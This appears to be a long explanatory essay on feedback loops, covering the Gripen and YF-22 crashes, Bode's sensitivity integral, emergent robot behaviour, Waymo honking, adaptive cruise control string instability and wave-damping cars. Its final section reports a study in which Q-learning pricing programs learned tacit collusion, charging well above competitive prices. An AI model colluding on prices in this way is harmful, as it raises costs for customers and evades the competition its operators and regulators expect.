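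The aircraft rolled past level. When the pilot moved the stick left and forward to stop it, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed. From then on, the delay between stick and response grew in both roll and pitch. He pulled back hard to bring the nose up, and because of the delays, the stabilising software was also commanding that movement. The nose shot up, and the surfaces could not move fast enough to stop it, even with the stick fully forward. The aircraft stalled, and the pilot ejected. The aircraft had become uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn. It fell on an island in the city, where about fifteen people reported injuries, mostly minor.

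Apart from a failed map display, everything on board had worked as designed. The stick moved freely on its springs, so the pilot could not feel through it how close the control surfaces were to their limits. There was a rate-limiting warning, but the designers had delayed all warnings by about a second to avoid false alarms, and this one appeared too late for the pilot to act.

SHK blamed an imbalance in the control system, which let the pilot give commands faster than the control surfaces could carry them out. During development, engineers had found that the aircraft could stall in this way, but they judged the margin sufficient because they assumed pilots would not steer like that. This was an assumption about the environment, much like Boeing's about its crews. SHK called it reasonable, but said that engineers already knew enough about PIO and rate limits that they should have analysed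 the problem more deeply.

Simulator tests were a poor check on the assumption. SHK's report compares three test pilots' landings in the simulator with real ones in similar turbulence. All three moved the stick less in the simulator. On the scale used, one pilot's activity was 7 in the simulator and 24 in the air. The simulator did not move, its view was simple, and nobody's life was at stake. Such a test could represent the aircraft accurately but still misrepresent how a pilot would control it in flight.

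#### The YF-22 crash

In 1992, a prototype of the American F-22 fighter crashed at Edwards Air Force Base as the test pilot, Thomas Morgenfeld, began to climb away from a low pass over the runway. The investigators found no malfunction, according to Michael Dornheim's summary of the Air Force's findings in *Aviation Week*, reposted in the pilots' forum thread *F-22 Prang at NAS Fallon, Nevada* (2018).

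Morgenfeld raised the landing gear while briefly pushing the stick fully forward. Raising the gear switched the software to different control laws. With the swivelling engine nozzles active, full forward stick now commanded a nose-down rate of 10.5° per second instead of 2.6°. To prevent a jolt, the software added an opposing nose-up command that would fade over four seconds. When Morgenfeld released the stick 0.2 seconds later, the remaining nose-up command raised the nose more strongly than full back stick would have with the gear down. He pushed fully forward again, and the tail surfaces reached their maximum speed of 60° per second.

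In the recorded data, the pilot's stick movements lagged the aircraft's pitching by 0.15 seconds, the tail lagged the stick by 0.05 seconds, and the pitching lagged the tail by 0.35 seconds. These delays totalled 0.55 seconds, half the oscillation's period of 1.1 seconds. A correction that arrives half a cycle late has the wrong sign, so it adds to the motion it should oppose. Rate limiting then added another 0.3 seconds of delay.

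Morgenfeld thought something had broken. The aircraft hit the runway less than nine seconds after he raised the landing gear. He was later surprised to learn how much forward stick he had used.

Afterwards, investigators reproduced the conditions in a simulator. When pilots tried aggressively to reach a target pitch angle, they always caused a large oscillation that did not die down. When they flew less aggressively, they reached the angle easily. If they let go of the stick during a large oscillation, it quickly died out. This last result is the clearest evidence that the pilot was part of the oscillating loop, since removing the pilot stopped the oscillation. The evidence does not depend on the investigators' more controversial assumption that a pilot in a pilot-induced oscillation responds to felt acceleration instead of the visible pitch angle.

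Two minutes before the crash, the same aircraft had made the same manoeuvre smoothly with the nozzles active. David Moorhouse, who led the engineering evaluation, said that engineers can predict that an aircraft is susceptible to pilot-induced oscillation (PIO), but not when it will happen. Triggers vary widely. A later F/A-22 went into a growing oscillation after crossing another aircraft's wake, according to FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe*. The aircraft recovered automatically, but only after reaching −11.7g against a limit of −0.5g.

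### Bode's sensitivity integral

Delay also has a cost in loops that stay stable. To measure it, let L(iω) be the factor by which a signal of frequency ω changes on one trip round the loop, leaving out the minus sign of negative feedback. The *sensitivity* is

S = 1/(1 + L)

The size of the sensitivity function, |S(iω)|, is the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω with feedback, divided by its effect without feedback. For a hill of constant slope, the cruise control has L = 100 and S = 1/101.

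L is generally a complex number, because the loop shifts a signal in time as well as changing its size. If the shift is half a cycle, L is negative. With L = −0.5, S is 2, so the feedback doubles the disturbance it is supposed to suppress.

When k = 0.5, well inside the stable range, the controller with the old measurement cuts the effect of a disturbance that repeats every 60 steps to 21% of what it would be without feedback, but doubles the effect of one that repeats every six steps. Raising k to 0.9 cuts the effect of the slow disturbance further, to 12%, but makes the effect of the fast one ten times as large as it would be without feedback.

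The engineer Hendrik Bode found that a trade of this kind is unavoidable. His result has four conditions:

- The loop is linear, so doubling a signal doubles the response, and its properties do not change over time.
- It has one measured quantity and one action.
- The closed loop is stable.
- L falls faster than 1/ω at high frequencies. This is the case if neither the plant nor the controller can respond to arbitrarily fast signals.

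Then, integrating over all frequencies from zero to infinity,

∫ ln|S(iω)| dω = π · Σ Re(pⱼ)

The pⱼ are the *unstable open-loop poles*, whose real parts are the rates at which deviations would grow if the loop were cut. The logarithm is negative where feedback suppresses disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. If there are no unstable poles, the right-hand side is zero, so the negative and positive areas must cancel. If the plant is unstable, the positive area is larger.

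When a disturbance is slow, a delayed correction arrives while the disturbance is still pushing the same way, so it opposes it. If the disturbance is fast enough, the correction arrives so late in the cycle that it pushes with the disturbance instead. Strengthening the correction therefore reduces the effect of slow disturbances but amplifies fast ones. Changing the controller can shift this amplification to other frequencies but cannot eliminate it. In a line of cars, the amplification can build up from one car to the next.

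Stein calls the conserved quantity "dirt" and compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who has to pile the earth up somewhere else. The pile represents amplification. Stein argues that spreading it unnoticeably thin over an endless range of high frequencies would require the loop to behave precisely as designed at all of them, which no hardware does. Above some frequency, which he calls the *available bandwidth*, metal bends, computers sample too slowly and engineers no longer know the plant's response, so all the amplification has to fit below it.

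This gives a simple estimate. If a plant has one unstable pole p and an available bandwidth Ω, and the designer spreads the amplification evenly, then every disturbance in that range grows by a factor of at least

e^(πp/Ω)

For a stick with its weight at the top, p is √(g/length), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at about 2 Hz, or 12.6 radians per second. The factor is then 2.2 for a one-metre stick and 4.8 for a 25-centimetre one, which explains why short sticks are so hard to balance.

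In some flight conditions, the X-29 had an unstable pole of 6 per second, so an uncorrected deviation would double in about 0.12 seconds. Its available bandwidth was about 40 radians per second, because the fuselage began to bend at roughly that frequency and its computers could not handle much faster signals. With these limits, stabilising the aircraft meant amplifying disturbances at some frequencies by a factor of at least 1.6. The designers also wanted the controller to suppress slow disturbances, which raised the factor to about 1.75, and at that level no controller could meet the usual military standard for stability. Several design teams found this out late in the project, after heated arguments. According to Stein, their modern design software had obscured the limit, although it can be derived from Bode's integral in a few lines.

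### What stability margins assume

Control engineers have known about these effects for decades and design for them. The *gain margin* is the factor by which the gain could rise before the loop became unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag, expressed as an angle, that the loop could tolerate at the frequency where L has magnitude 1. The usual standard for military flight controls is a gain margin of 6 decibels, which is a factor of two, and a phase margin of 45°. A loop governed by dx/dt = −k·x(t−τ) meets both requirements when kτ is at most π/4, half the value at which it becomes unstable.

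A feedback loop can have a wide stability margin even with a person in it. *Why Pilots Cause Oscillations* (2025), an account of a student exercise, models a person with a joystick as a simple controller with a delay of 0.31 seconds. The simulated aircraft and pilot together had a phase margin of about 47° at 1.8 radians per second, so the loop could tolerate nearly half a second of extra delay before becoming unstable.

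When engineers know the plant well, margins usually prevent instability. Even the X-29, which flew under a special exemption from the standard, completed several years of successful tests. The margins its engineers measured in flight closely matched the prediction from Bode's integral.

But stability margins describe a linear loop, and rate limiting makes the loop nonlinear. Klyde's control surface has a delay of 0.05 seconds for a ±5° command and more than four times that for ±30°, so a phase margin calculated for small movements does not apply to large ones. SHK similarly found that the stick movements in the 1989 crash exceeded the range for which the designers had calculated the margins.

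Margins also fail if the loop's properties change by more than the margin allows. Raising the YF-22's landing gear made the aircraft between 23% and 155% more sensitive to the stick, depending on the command. A 155% increase multiplies the sensitivity by 2.55, which would exceed a gain margin of two.

The standard margins also measure tolerance to only one change at a time. A loop with kτ = π/4 stays stable if either its gain or its delay rises by half. If both rise by half, kτ grows by a factor of 2.25 and the loop becomes unstable. In the YF-22, the gain and the delay increased within seconds of each other.

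When a person is part of the loop, the stability calculation must include how strongly that person will react. SHK notes that different pilots can give different handling scores to the same aircraft with identical software. It recommended more test flights that resemble operational flying, because engineers can't establish from ground simulation alone how pilot and aircraft behave together.

Engineers have also tried to let pilots feel the limits. Klyde and colleagues built a stick that pushes back when the control surfaces fall behind the pilot's commands, and software that lowers the gain at the same time. Experienced test pilots tried both in a Learjet modified to imitate other aircraft, and Klyde reports that the flights validated the approach.

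## Stable patterns that nobody programmed

Feedback loops can also settle into behaviour that nothing in the controller describes but that is calmer and looks more useful than the dangerous oscillations of the Gripen and the YF-22. Examples include approaching a light and rolling across a floor.

### Braitenberg's vehicles

In *Vehicles* (1984), the neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg described a series of small carts as thought experiments. One of the simplest has two light sensors at the front and two motor-driven wheels at the back. A wire runs from each sensor to one motor, and a stronger reading makes that wheel turn faster. Write sₗ and sᵣ for the left and right readings, vₗ and vᵣ for the wheel speeds, and F for a function that rises with the reading. If the wires run straight back,

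vₗ = F(sₗ), vᵣ = F(sᵣ)

If the wires cross,

vₗ = F(sᵣ), vᵣ = F(sₗ)

With the wheels a distance d apart, the cart turns left at the rate

ω = (vᵣ − vₗ)/d

Suppose a lamp is ahead and to the left, so the left sensor reads 12 and the right reads 10. The wheels are 10 cm apart, and each wheel's speed in centimetres per second equals the reading it receives. With straight wires, the left wheel runs at 12 and the right at 10, so the cart turns right, away from the lamp, at 0.2 radians (about 11°) per second. Crossing the wires swaps the two speeds, and the cart turns left at the same rate. Once it faces the lamp, the readings are equal and it drives straight ahead, speeding up as the light gets stronger.

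Rañó, in *A Model and Formal Analysis of Braitenberg Vehicles 2 and 3*, shows that a cart stops turning at two headings, directly towards the light and directly away from it. Only one of them is stable, and the wiring determines which. Making F fall with the reading instead of rise reverses the outcome again, so there are four carts. Braitenberg gave them psychological names:

| Wires | Stronger light makes the wheel | Cart turns | Near the light | Braitenberg's name |
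|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | faster | away | fast | fear |
| Crossed | faster | towards | fast | aggression |
| Straight | slower | towards | slow | love |
| Crossed | slower | away | slow | exploration |

Braitenberg called his general lesson the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles*, a programmer's introduction to a vehicle simulator, explains that guessing a machine's structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. One reason, shown in the table, is that someone who sees only that a cart turns towards a lamp cannot tell whether it has crossed wires and a rising F or straight wires and a falling F. Measuring the cart's speed near the lamp would distinguish these two designs, but a cart with a camera and a map could imitate either.

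Inventing a machine is also easier than foreseeing everything it will do. In one of Braitenberg's later carts, the wheel speeds up as the light gets stronger, reaches a maximum, and then slows down again. Braitenberg warned, as quoted in notes from the University of Sussex, that readers would have "a hard time imagining the variety of behavior" it displays. Even the simplest carts took decades to analyse. Rano (2012) published the first mathematical model of the "aggression" cart 28 years after the book, in *A systematic analysis of the Braitenberg vehicle 2b for point-like stimulus sources*, and found unexpected paths around even a single light. In *Results on the Convergence of Braitenberg Vehicle 3a*, Rano reports that the "love" cart, which looks as if it should drive up to the light and stop, can instead oscillate or repeat a path.

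The crossed wiring also works on a real robot. In *The bio-inspired chaotic robot*, Rañó replaced the light with the free floor area that a laser scanner detected on each side, and ran the robot in a square arena 5.3 metres wide. With a square block in the middle, the robot drove 27 regular laps in the same direction. With two blocks at opposite sides, its path varied more. Rañó then shortened the scanner's range, and the robot drove for over half an hour without any clear pattern. He calls this path *chaotic*, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grow until long-term prediction fails. He proved mathematically that such carts can be chaotic, but judged the robot's own path by eye.

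### Walter's tortoises

Shalizi points out in a review of Braitenberg's book that similar devices existed long before it. The best known are the "tortoises" of the neurophysiologist W. Grey Walter, who built the first two, Elmer and Elsie, around 1948 and published their design in *The Design of M. Speculatrix* (1953). Elsie had one photocell and two vacuum-tube amplifiers, which drove relays for the steering and drive motors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie*.

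A robot tortoise approached moderate light and turned away from bright light, and the threshold for turning away depended on its battery charge. Its charging hutch contained a bright lamp. The tortoise moved around near the hutch when its battery was full and went in when the battery ran low. Nothing in the circuit represented a hutch or a need to recharge.

The tortoises also moved along mirrors in a regular zigzag. *W. Grey Walter's Tortoises*, a page on a robot-history site, explains that each tortoise had a small lamp on its head that showed when the steering motor was turning and went out whenever the photocell received enough light. When a tortoise faced a mirror, its photocell detected the lamp's reflection and the lamp went out. This removed the reflection, so the lamp came on again.

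Walter said that this zigzag occurred "always and only" when a tortoise was responding to its own reflection. He wrote in 1950 that such behaviour in an animal might count as evidence of some self-awareness, according to Nautilus' *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*. The lamp circuit explains the zigzag without self-awareness, which shows how hard it is to infer a cause by watching behaviour. Walter published little scientific data on the tortoises, and *Self-recognition and the Mirror Dance* notes that the famous drawing of the dance in *Scientific American* looks nothing like the regular zigzag.

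### Ashby's homeostat

Walter's tortoises had fixed circuits, but the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine in the late 1940s that changed its own wiring. His homeostat had four identical units, each with a pivoting magnet on top. The position of each magnet set an electric current that flowed to all four units and pushed their magnets one way or the other.

After a small push, the magnets returned to the centre with some wirings and swung to the ends of their range with others. When a magnet went too far, a stepping switch in its unit moved to the next of 25 settings, which Ashby had chosen at random, changing the strength and direction of the unit's connections. The switches kept stepping until the magnets stayed near the centre. If Ashby reversed a connection or tied two magnets together, the switches started stepping again and usually reached another stable wiring.

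Ashby specified the limits for the magnets and left the wiring to the search. Four switches with 25 settings each have 390,625 combinations, so the machine could succeed quickly only because many of them were stable. If stable combinations become rarer as interacting units are added, a blind search like this becomes much slower. The search also stops at any wiring that keeps the magnets within their limits, whatever else that wiring does.

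### Genghis

*A Robot that Walks; Emergent Behaviors from a Carefully Evolved Network* (Brooks, 1989) describes a six-legged robot, later known as Genghis, that weighed about a kilogram. Its controller was a network of 57 *state machines*, small programs that each read a few numbers and sent a few messages.

The robot walked using four kinds of machine, none of which contained an instruction to move the body. The first lifted a leg. The second swung any raised leg forward. The third added up the forward and backward angles of all six legs and moved the legs to bring the total back to zero, so the legs on the ground swung backwards and pushed the body forward. The fourth put the raised leg down.

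The gait was still partly programmed, because another machine set the order of the steps, lifting either three legs every 1.2 seconds or one leg every 0.4 seconds. This basic walk also emerged from parts of the controller acting on one another, without feedback from the ground or any other loop through the world.

A later addition used feedback from the ground to make each leg back off when the force on it grew too large. On a test course with an obstacle 5 cm high, this reduced the variation in the robot's pitch by about a third. But when the robot tilted steeply, the legs at its lower end carried most of the weight, so they backed off and that end sagged, which increased the tilt in a positive feedback loop. Brooks added two machines that switched off this response during steep tilts, which reduced the variation by roughly another sixth. With all its layers in place, the robot could follow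 a slowly walking person, although the messages to its legs contained nothing about people.

### The barrel robots

*The sensorimotor loop as a dynamical system* (Sándor, Jahn and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulated robot simple enough to show the whole process. The robot is a barrel with a radius of one metre that lies on its side and rolls without slipping. Inside, a heavy ball slides along a rod that runs across the barrel through its centre. When the ball is off-centre, its weight can turn the barrel.

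A single artificial neuron controls the ball. Its measurement y is the ball's position on the rod, from −1 to 1, and its action u is a target position. A simulated spring with damping pulls the ball from y towards u. For a barrel of this size, the neuron's equations reduce to

u = tanh(a(y − b)/2)

db/dt = εa·u

The function tanh keeps the target between the ends of the rod, and a is the gain. The threshold b drifts towards the ball's position at a speed set by the adaption rate ε. If the ball is to the right of b, the target is to the right of the centre, and b moves right. If something held the ball still, b would catch up with it and the target would return to the centre.

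Neither equation contains the barrel's angle or speed. The barrel affects the neuron only by moving the ball. As the barrel rolls, the rod tilts, and gravity and centrifugal force shift the ball along it. The neuron then changes the target, the spring moves the ball, and the ball's weight acts on the barrel.

With a = 1.9 and ε = 0.25, this loop has three stable patterns, all of them limit cycles. In one, the barrel stays where it is while the ball moves up and down the upright rod. In another, the barrel rolls continuously and the ball completes one cycle per revolution. In the third, the barrel also rolls, but the ball completes three cycles per revolution. Changing ε changes which patterns exist. The figures here are approximate and apply to a = 1.9:

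| Adaption rate ε | When the barrel is not rolling | Ball cycles per revolution when rolling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 to 0.05 | ball at rest | 1 |
| 0.05 to 0.19 | ball oscillates | 1 |
| 0.19 to 0.55 | ball oscillates | 1 or 3 |
| 0.55 to 0.61 | ball oscillates | 3 |

The first row is the clearest evidence that the whole loop produces the rolling. If someone prevents the barrel from rolling, the ball comes to rest and the neuron does nothing more, but the same neuron keeps the barrel going if it is already rolling. Holding either the threshold or the barrel's speed fixed makes the motion die out.

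A second version of the barrel has another rod at right angles to the first, with its own ball and neuron. It can also roll with five ball cycles per revolution. The two neurons exchange no signals, and only the barrel's movement brings them into step. Sándor and colleagues kicked this barrel at random and found further patterns, including one with 21 cycles per revolution. They could not rule out an infinite series, and they had no complete list of what the robot could do even though they knew every equation in the controller.

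### Basins of attraction

The *basin of attraction* of an attractor is the set of starting states from which the loop settles into it. The backwards thermostat has one basin for warm rooms and another for cool ones. The barrel's basins are harder to picture because its state includes the position and speed of the ball, the angle and speed of the barrel, and the threshold. A push can move the state from one basin to another, and the barrel continues in a new pattern after the push ends.

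The same controller with the same settings can therefore behave differently depending on how it started. An engineer who always starts the barrel at rest might never see it roll, and repeating that test would reveal little more. Patterns with small basins are especially easy to miss. In the two-rod barrel, the patterns with many cycles per revolution have smaller basins than the common ones.

Timing can matter as much as the starting position. At ε = 0.017, the one-rod barrel rocks back and forth in place. Sándor and colleagues raised ε to 0.02, where the barrel rolls steadily. The barrel rolled right when they made this change at second 45 of the simulation, and left when they made it at second 53. The direction depended on where the barrel was in its rocking motion when ε changed, not on the new value of ε.

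Obstacles can also remove an attractor. *Embodied robots driven by self-organized environmental feedback* (Kubandt, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated snake-like train of five cars. Each wheel had its own one-neuron controller, which measured only that wheel's angle and exchanged no signals with the other controllers. On flat ground the train had one attractor for moving forwards and another for moving backwards, and its starting state determined which one it reached. The train had no sensor that could detect a wall, but when it hit one, it could no longer move forwards, so its state moved towards the backward attractor and it reversed.

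The train also pushed a loose box in an ever-tighter spiral. It slowed as it pushed until the forward pattern disappeared, and then it backed away. The controllers had no representation of the box and no goal of moving it, although an observer could easily conclude that the train had tried to move the box and given up.

### Homeokinesis

A designer can also make a loop search for such patterns. *Homeokinesis*, which Ralf Der and colleagues developed, is a learning method that gets a robot moving without giving it a task. Der (2008), in *Artificial Life from the Principle of Homeokinesis*, uses two neural networks. One is the controller π, which turns the sensor reading y into a motor command. The other is a *self-model* F, which predicts the next reading y′ from that command:

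y′ = F(π(y)) + ξ

where ξ is the prediction error. The self-model learns continuously from the readings that actually follow.

If the controller learned only to make ξ small, the robot could succeed by lying still, because its readings would be easy to predict. Der's controller instead learns to reduce the *time-loop error*. At each step, the program works backwards to find the reading ŷ from which the model would have predicted the actual outcome as closely as possible. It then compares ŷ with the real earlier reading:

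E = (ŷ − y)²

The effect is easiest to see with one sensor. Let g be the sensitivity of the loop, meaning how much a small change in one reading changes the next one according to the model. To account for a prediction error of ξ, the earlier reading would have to differ by about ξ/g, so

E ≈ ξ²/g²

This quantity, E, falls when predictions improve and when the loop becomes more sensitive. With a prediction error of 0.1, for example, E is 0.04 at g = 0.5 and 0.0025 at g = 2. Learning therefore strengthens the feedback until small disturbances grow into movement. If the movement becomes too wild, the model predicts it badly and ξ rises, which raises E again. The robot tends towards movement that is active but still fairly predictable.

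Der tested this on simulated robots that could sense only the angles of their own joints. A four-legged "dog" started with a controller that did nothing, and after about an hour it was jumping and hopping on its hind legs. Placed inside three nested square barriers, it eventually climbed over all of them, though it had no goal of getting out and often turned back. A simulated snake in a narrow pit repeatedly coiled up and sometimes uncoiled so fast that it escaped.

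The evidence here is weaker than for the barrels, because Der describes typical runs and provides videos but does not count how often each behaviour appeared. The first dog also had a large weightless box on its back to stop it falling over. A later dog with a spherical body could get back on its feet without the box, usually by thrashing its legs.

### A real arm

Der and Georg Martius later moved from simulations to a real robot arm, with motors that move it through tendons and springs. The arm is difficult to control by conventional methods because tightening one tendon changes the tension in all the others. Their newer controllers are simpler than the one for homeokinesis. The controller in *Self-organized control for musculoskeletal robots* (Der and Martius, 2018) computes motor commands from recent sensor readings. Its rule strengthens any relationship between how fast one reading changes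 and how fast another changes shortly afterwards. The rule contains no target movement and no description of the objects the arm holds.

A weight hung from the arm changed the tension in the springs as it made small swings. The controller amplified these changes until the weight swung steadily in a circle. With a bottle holding a little water attached, the arm made brief shaking movements. When the bottle was half full, the water pushed back harder, and the shaking became stronger and lasted longer. In *Dynamical self-consistency leads to behavioral development and emergent social interactions in robots*, Der and Martius report a related experiment in which the arm learned to turn a wheel.

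The shaking also depended on the slight sway of the post that supported the arm. When someone held the post still, the shaking stopped at once. In one run, the experimenters stopped the arm by hand and released it three seconds later, and it settled into a different movement. The controller had stayed on throughout, but its history of readings had changed.

These experiments show that the effect is real and persists despite the friction and slack of physical hardware, and the published equations allow other researchers to reproduce it. The experiments cannot show how often the effect occurs in machines built for a job, because Der and Martius deliberately made the loop slightly unstable so that it would start moving by itself, whereas engineers usually add margins to prevent this. The unprogrammed movements did no damage. The arm's shoulder dislocates easily when its tendons go slack, but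 the controller kept them tight in all these experiments and the shoulder never dislocated.

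## Several controllers acting on one another

The wheels of the simulated train had separate controllers, but the train's body linked them. A road, a car park or a market can link separate machines in the same way. Each machine's actions then affect what the others sense, so controllers that work well alone can cause problems when they interact.

### Honking robotaxis

In 2024 Waymo rented a parking lot beside a San Francisco apartment building to hold its driverless taxis between rides. From 28 July the cars honked at one another, often in the middle of the night. One neighbour, Randol White, complained in the Los Angeles Times' *Driverless Waymo taxis disturb peace, sleep in Bay Area by honking* that there was nobody in the cars to talk to.

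The cause was a new safety rule that made a Waymo honk if another car reversed towards it and came too close. The company said the rule had worked well in the city, but "we didn't quite anticipate it would happen so often in ...", according to CBS News' *Waymo's driverless cars honk at each other, waking neighbors*.

On a street, the reversing car usually has a human driver, who may not have looked and who can stop on hearing the horn. In the lot, it was another Waymo, whose sensors already covered every direction. More than two dozen cars were parking there, so an event that is rare on the street became frequent. Sophia Tung, a software engineer who livestreamed the lot, noticed that the honking got worse when the cars bunched up or queued into the street, according to NewsNation's *Driverless Waymo cars still honking despite software fix*. The cars seem to have set off each other's horns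 by moving, and nobody reported that one honk provoked another.

Newser reports that, according to Waymo, the company's first fix stopped the honking in the lot but led to a jam on the street outside. Waymo then installed a second fix, but the honking returned at the weekend. Engadget's *Waymo director says the company's cars won't honk at each other anymore* reports that a Waymo director later announced on Tung's livestream that all the cars had a further update.

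### String stability

Cars in a lane are linked more tightly, because each car's speed is an input to the car behind. *Adaptive cruise control* (ACC) measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts its own car's speed to maintain it. A line of cars is *string stable* if a disturbance at the front shrinks as it passes down the line, and *string unstable* if it can grow.

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe each car with two equations. Write s for the gap, v for the car's speed and p for the speed of the car ahead. Leaving out sensor delay for now,

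ds/dt = p − v

dv/dt = k₁(s − η − tₕv) + k₂(p − v)

Here η is the gap the car keeps when stationary, and tₕ is the *time gap*, the extra distance it keeps per unit of speed. The first term speeds the car up when the gap is too long, and the second when the car ahead is pulling away. The gains k₁ and k₂ set how strongly the car reacts to each.

With tₕ = 1.5 seconds and k₁ = k₂ = 0.2, this controller works well behind a car moving at constant speed. After a small disturbance, the swings in speed shrink by about 63% every four seconds.

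Now suppose that the speed of the car ahead rises and falls slightly in a regular wave of frequency ω. For small deviations from steady driving, the two equations combine into

d²v/dt² + (k₁tₕ + k₂)·dv/dt + k₁v = k₂·dp/dt + k₁p

In a regular wave, taking a time derivative amounts to multiplying by iω. The follower's swing in speed, divided by the leader's, therefore has the size |G|, where

|G|² = (k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁tₕ + k₂)²ω²)

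The wave does not grow if |G| is at most 1, so the top of the fraction must not exceed the bottom. Multiplying out, cancelling k₁² and dividing by ω² gives

ω² + k₁²tₕ² + 2k₁k₂tₕ − 2k₁ ≥ 0

This is hardest to satisfy when the wave is slow and ω² is close to zero. For it to hold at every frequency, the other terms must be enough by themselves. Dividing them by k₁ gives the condition

k₁tₕ² + 2k₂tₕ ≥ 2

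Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*, give an equivalent condition for a general class of car-following models.

For the example, the left-hand side is 0.2 × 1.5² + 2 × 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.45 + 0.6 = 1.05, which is too small. Waves with a period longer than about 14 seconds grow from car to car. Those with a period of about 21 seconds grow the most, by 12% per car. A passenger would hardly notice a 12% increase, but after twenty cars the swing is ten times as large.

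The system would be string stable with the same gains and a time gap of 2.4 seconds, or with the same time gap and k₂ raised to about 0.52. Sensor delay makes the condition harder to meet. Gunter and colleagues use these settings with a delay of 0.1 seconds as an example of an unstable system.

### Cruise control on real cars

Gunter and colleagues tested commercial ACC systems on seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers. A lead car drove at preset speeds while a test car followed with its ACC on, for more than 1,200 miles in all. Because the manufacturers' software was secret, the researchers fitted the equations, including a delay, to the recorded speeds and gaps. All seven models were string unstable at both the shortest and longest following distances available. Without the delay, the fitted values put the left-hand side of the condition between 0.30 and 0.89, less than half the required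 value.

That result depends on the fitted model, so the researchers also tested a real line of cars. Seven identical sedans followed a lead car at 50 mph on their shortest following setting. When the lead car slowed by 6 mph, each car braked harder than the one in front, and the last slowed by 25 mph. The drop in speed therefore grew by an average factor of about 1.23 per car (1.23⁷ ≈ 25/6).

When the last car slowed to 25 mph, the minimum operating speed of its adaptive cruise control, the system handed control back to the driver. That driver was the least able to see the original cause and had to take over when the disturbance was largest. The fitted model underestimated the slowdown, predicting that this car would slow only to about 33 mph.

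Later results are mostly similar. Korbmacher and colleagues review experiments in Sweden and Hungary that found string instability in other commercial models, and a drive of almost 500 km on public roads in which lines of more than three or four cars became too unstable. They attribute this to manufacturers putting comfort and smooth driving first, which makes the systems slow to respond (1.7 to 2.5 seconds in the Swedish tests). One collection of experiments found that longer time gaps promoted stability, so the instability does not occur in every car at every setting.

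Earlier simulations had shown much better results. In one, congestion almost disappeared when a fifth of cars had suitable adaptive cruise control. The simulated controllers met the stability condition, unlike the ones manufacturers sold.

Whether ACC makes traffic worse also depends on how people drive. Human drivers are string unstable too, and Gunter and colleagues caution that commercial ACC might still amplify disturbances less than they do. Korbmacher and colleagues think it often amplifies them more. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (Lyu, Guo and Roncoli, 2026) provides more recent evidence for this second view, covering automated cars generally. The study fitted one car-following model to large sets of recorded human and automated driving, then simulated mixtures of the two. In most conditions, automated followers were more prone than human ones to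 amplify slow disturbances. The amplification was stronger when automated cars drove in clusters, because several of them then passed on the same disturbance in succession. But at medium and high speeds, automated cars let more traffic through, so road operators may have to choose between capacity and stability.

### Cars that damp waves

A line of cars can also become more stable if only one car changes how it drives. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017), Stern, Cui and colleagues put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. They told the drivers to drive as in rush hour and to catch up whenever a gap opened. Stop-and-go waves appeared in every experiment, although the track had no junctions, hills or lane changes to cause them.

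The researchers let each wave continue for at least 45 seconds before changing how one car drove. One of its controllers held a chosen average speed and slowed down only when the gap became unsafe. Another estimated the average from the car's own recent speeds. When the traffic ahead sped up, the car did not rush to close the gap, so it had room to keep moving when the traffic slowed again. The waves died down, fuel use fell by up to 40%, and up to 15% more cars passed per hour. A later review, *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), reports that heavy braking fell by 98% in one of the runs. A trained human driver who kept to the average speed also damped the waves, so the driving strategy did not require a computer.

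One car can do this because, on a single-lane ring, every disturbance has to pass through it. Suppose each of 20 human drivers amplifies a wave by 10%. Together they multiply it by about 6.7, so the controlled car must reduce the wave that reaches it to less than 15% of its size. Bahavarnia and Taha (2024) work out the general case in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?* With unlimited gain and no noise, one car could in theory stabilise any number of others. Real controllers have limited gains, so a stable ring needs some minimum share of automated cars.

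Open roads are harder because other drivers may cut into a large gap. In November 2022, a research consortium tried the idea with 100 cars on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a control system with two levels. A central program sent target speeds over the mobile network, and a controller in each car decided how closely it could match them given the traffic around it. The central program's outside traffic data was about three minutes old, and a traffic wave would have moved in that time, so the program had to estimate current conditions before choosing a target.

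Some of the cars used learned controllers, and *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that these smoothed traffic both in simulation and on the road. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that a single car with a hand-designed controller dissipated a stop-and-go wave, though the researchers expected only 1 to 3% of the surrounding traffic to be automated. The motorway result is weaker evidence than the ring-track result because the wave might have faded anyway, whereas the drivers on the track kept making waves until the controller was switched on.

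### Prices that programs learn

Competing sellers are linked through their customers, since each seller's best price depends on what the others charge. The economists Emilio Calvano, Giacomo Calzolari and colleagues studied programs that learn to set prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). In their main simulation, two programs each chose one of 15 prices in every period, and a formula divided the customers between them. Each program could see both prices from the previous period. It kept a table Q(s, p), which estimated the long-run profit from charging p after the previous prices s, and updated it after each period:

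Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, p) + α·(profit + δ·max Q(s′, p′))

Here α is the speed of learning, δ is the weight given to future profit, s′ is the new pair of prices, and the maximum is over the next price p′. The program usually chose the price with the highest estimate. It sometimes tried a random price instead, but less often over time.

This method, *Q-learning*, reliably finds the best policy when the rules of its environment stay fixed. Here each program's environment included another program that was also learning, so this guarantee did not apply.

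The programs could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to charge well above the competitive price. In most settings, two sellers gained 70 to 90% of the extra profit that perfect collusion would earn them over competition. The figure was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

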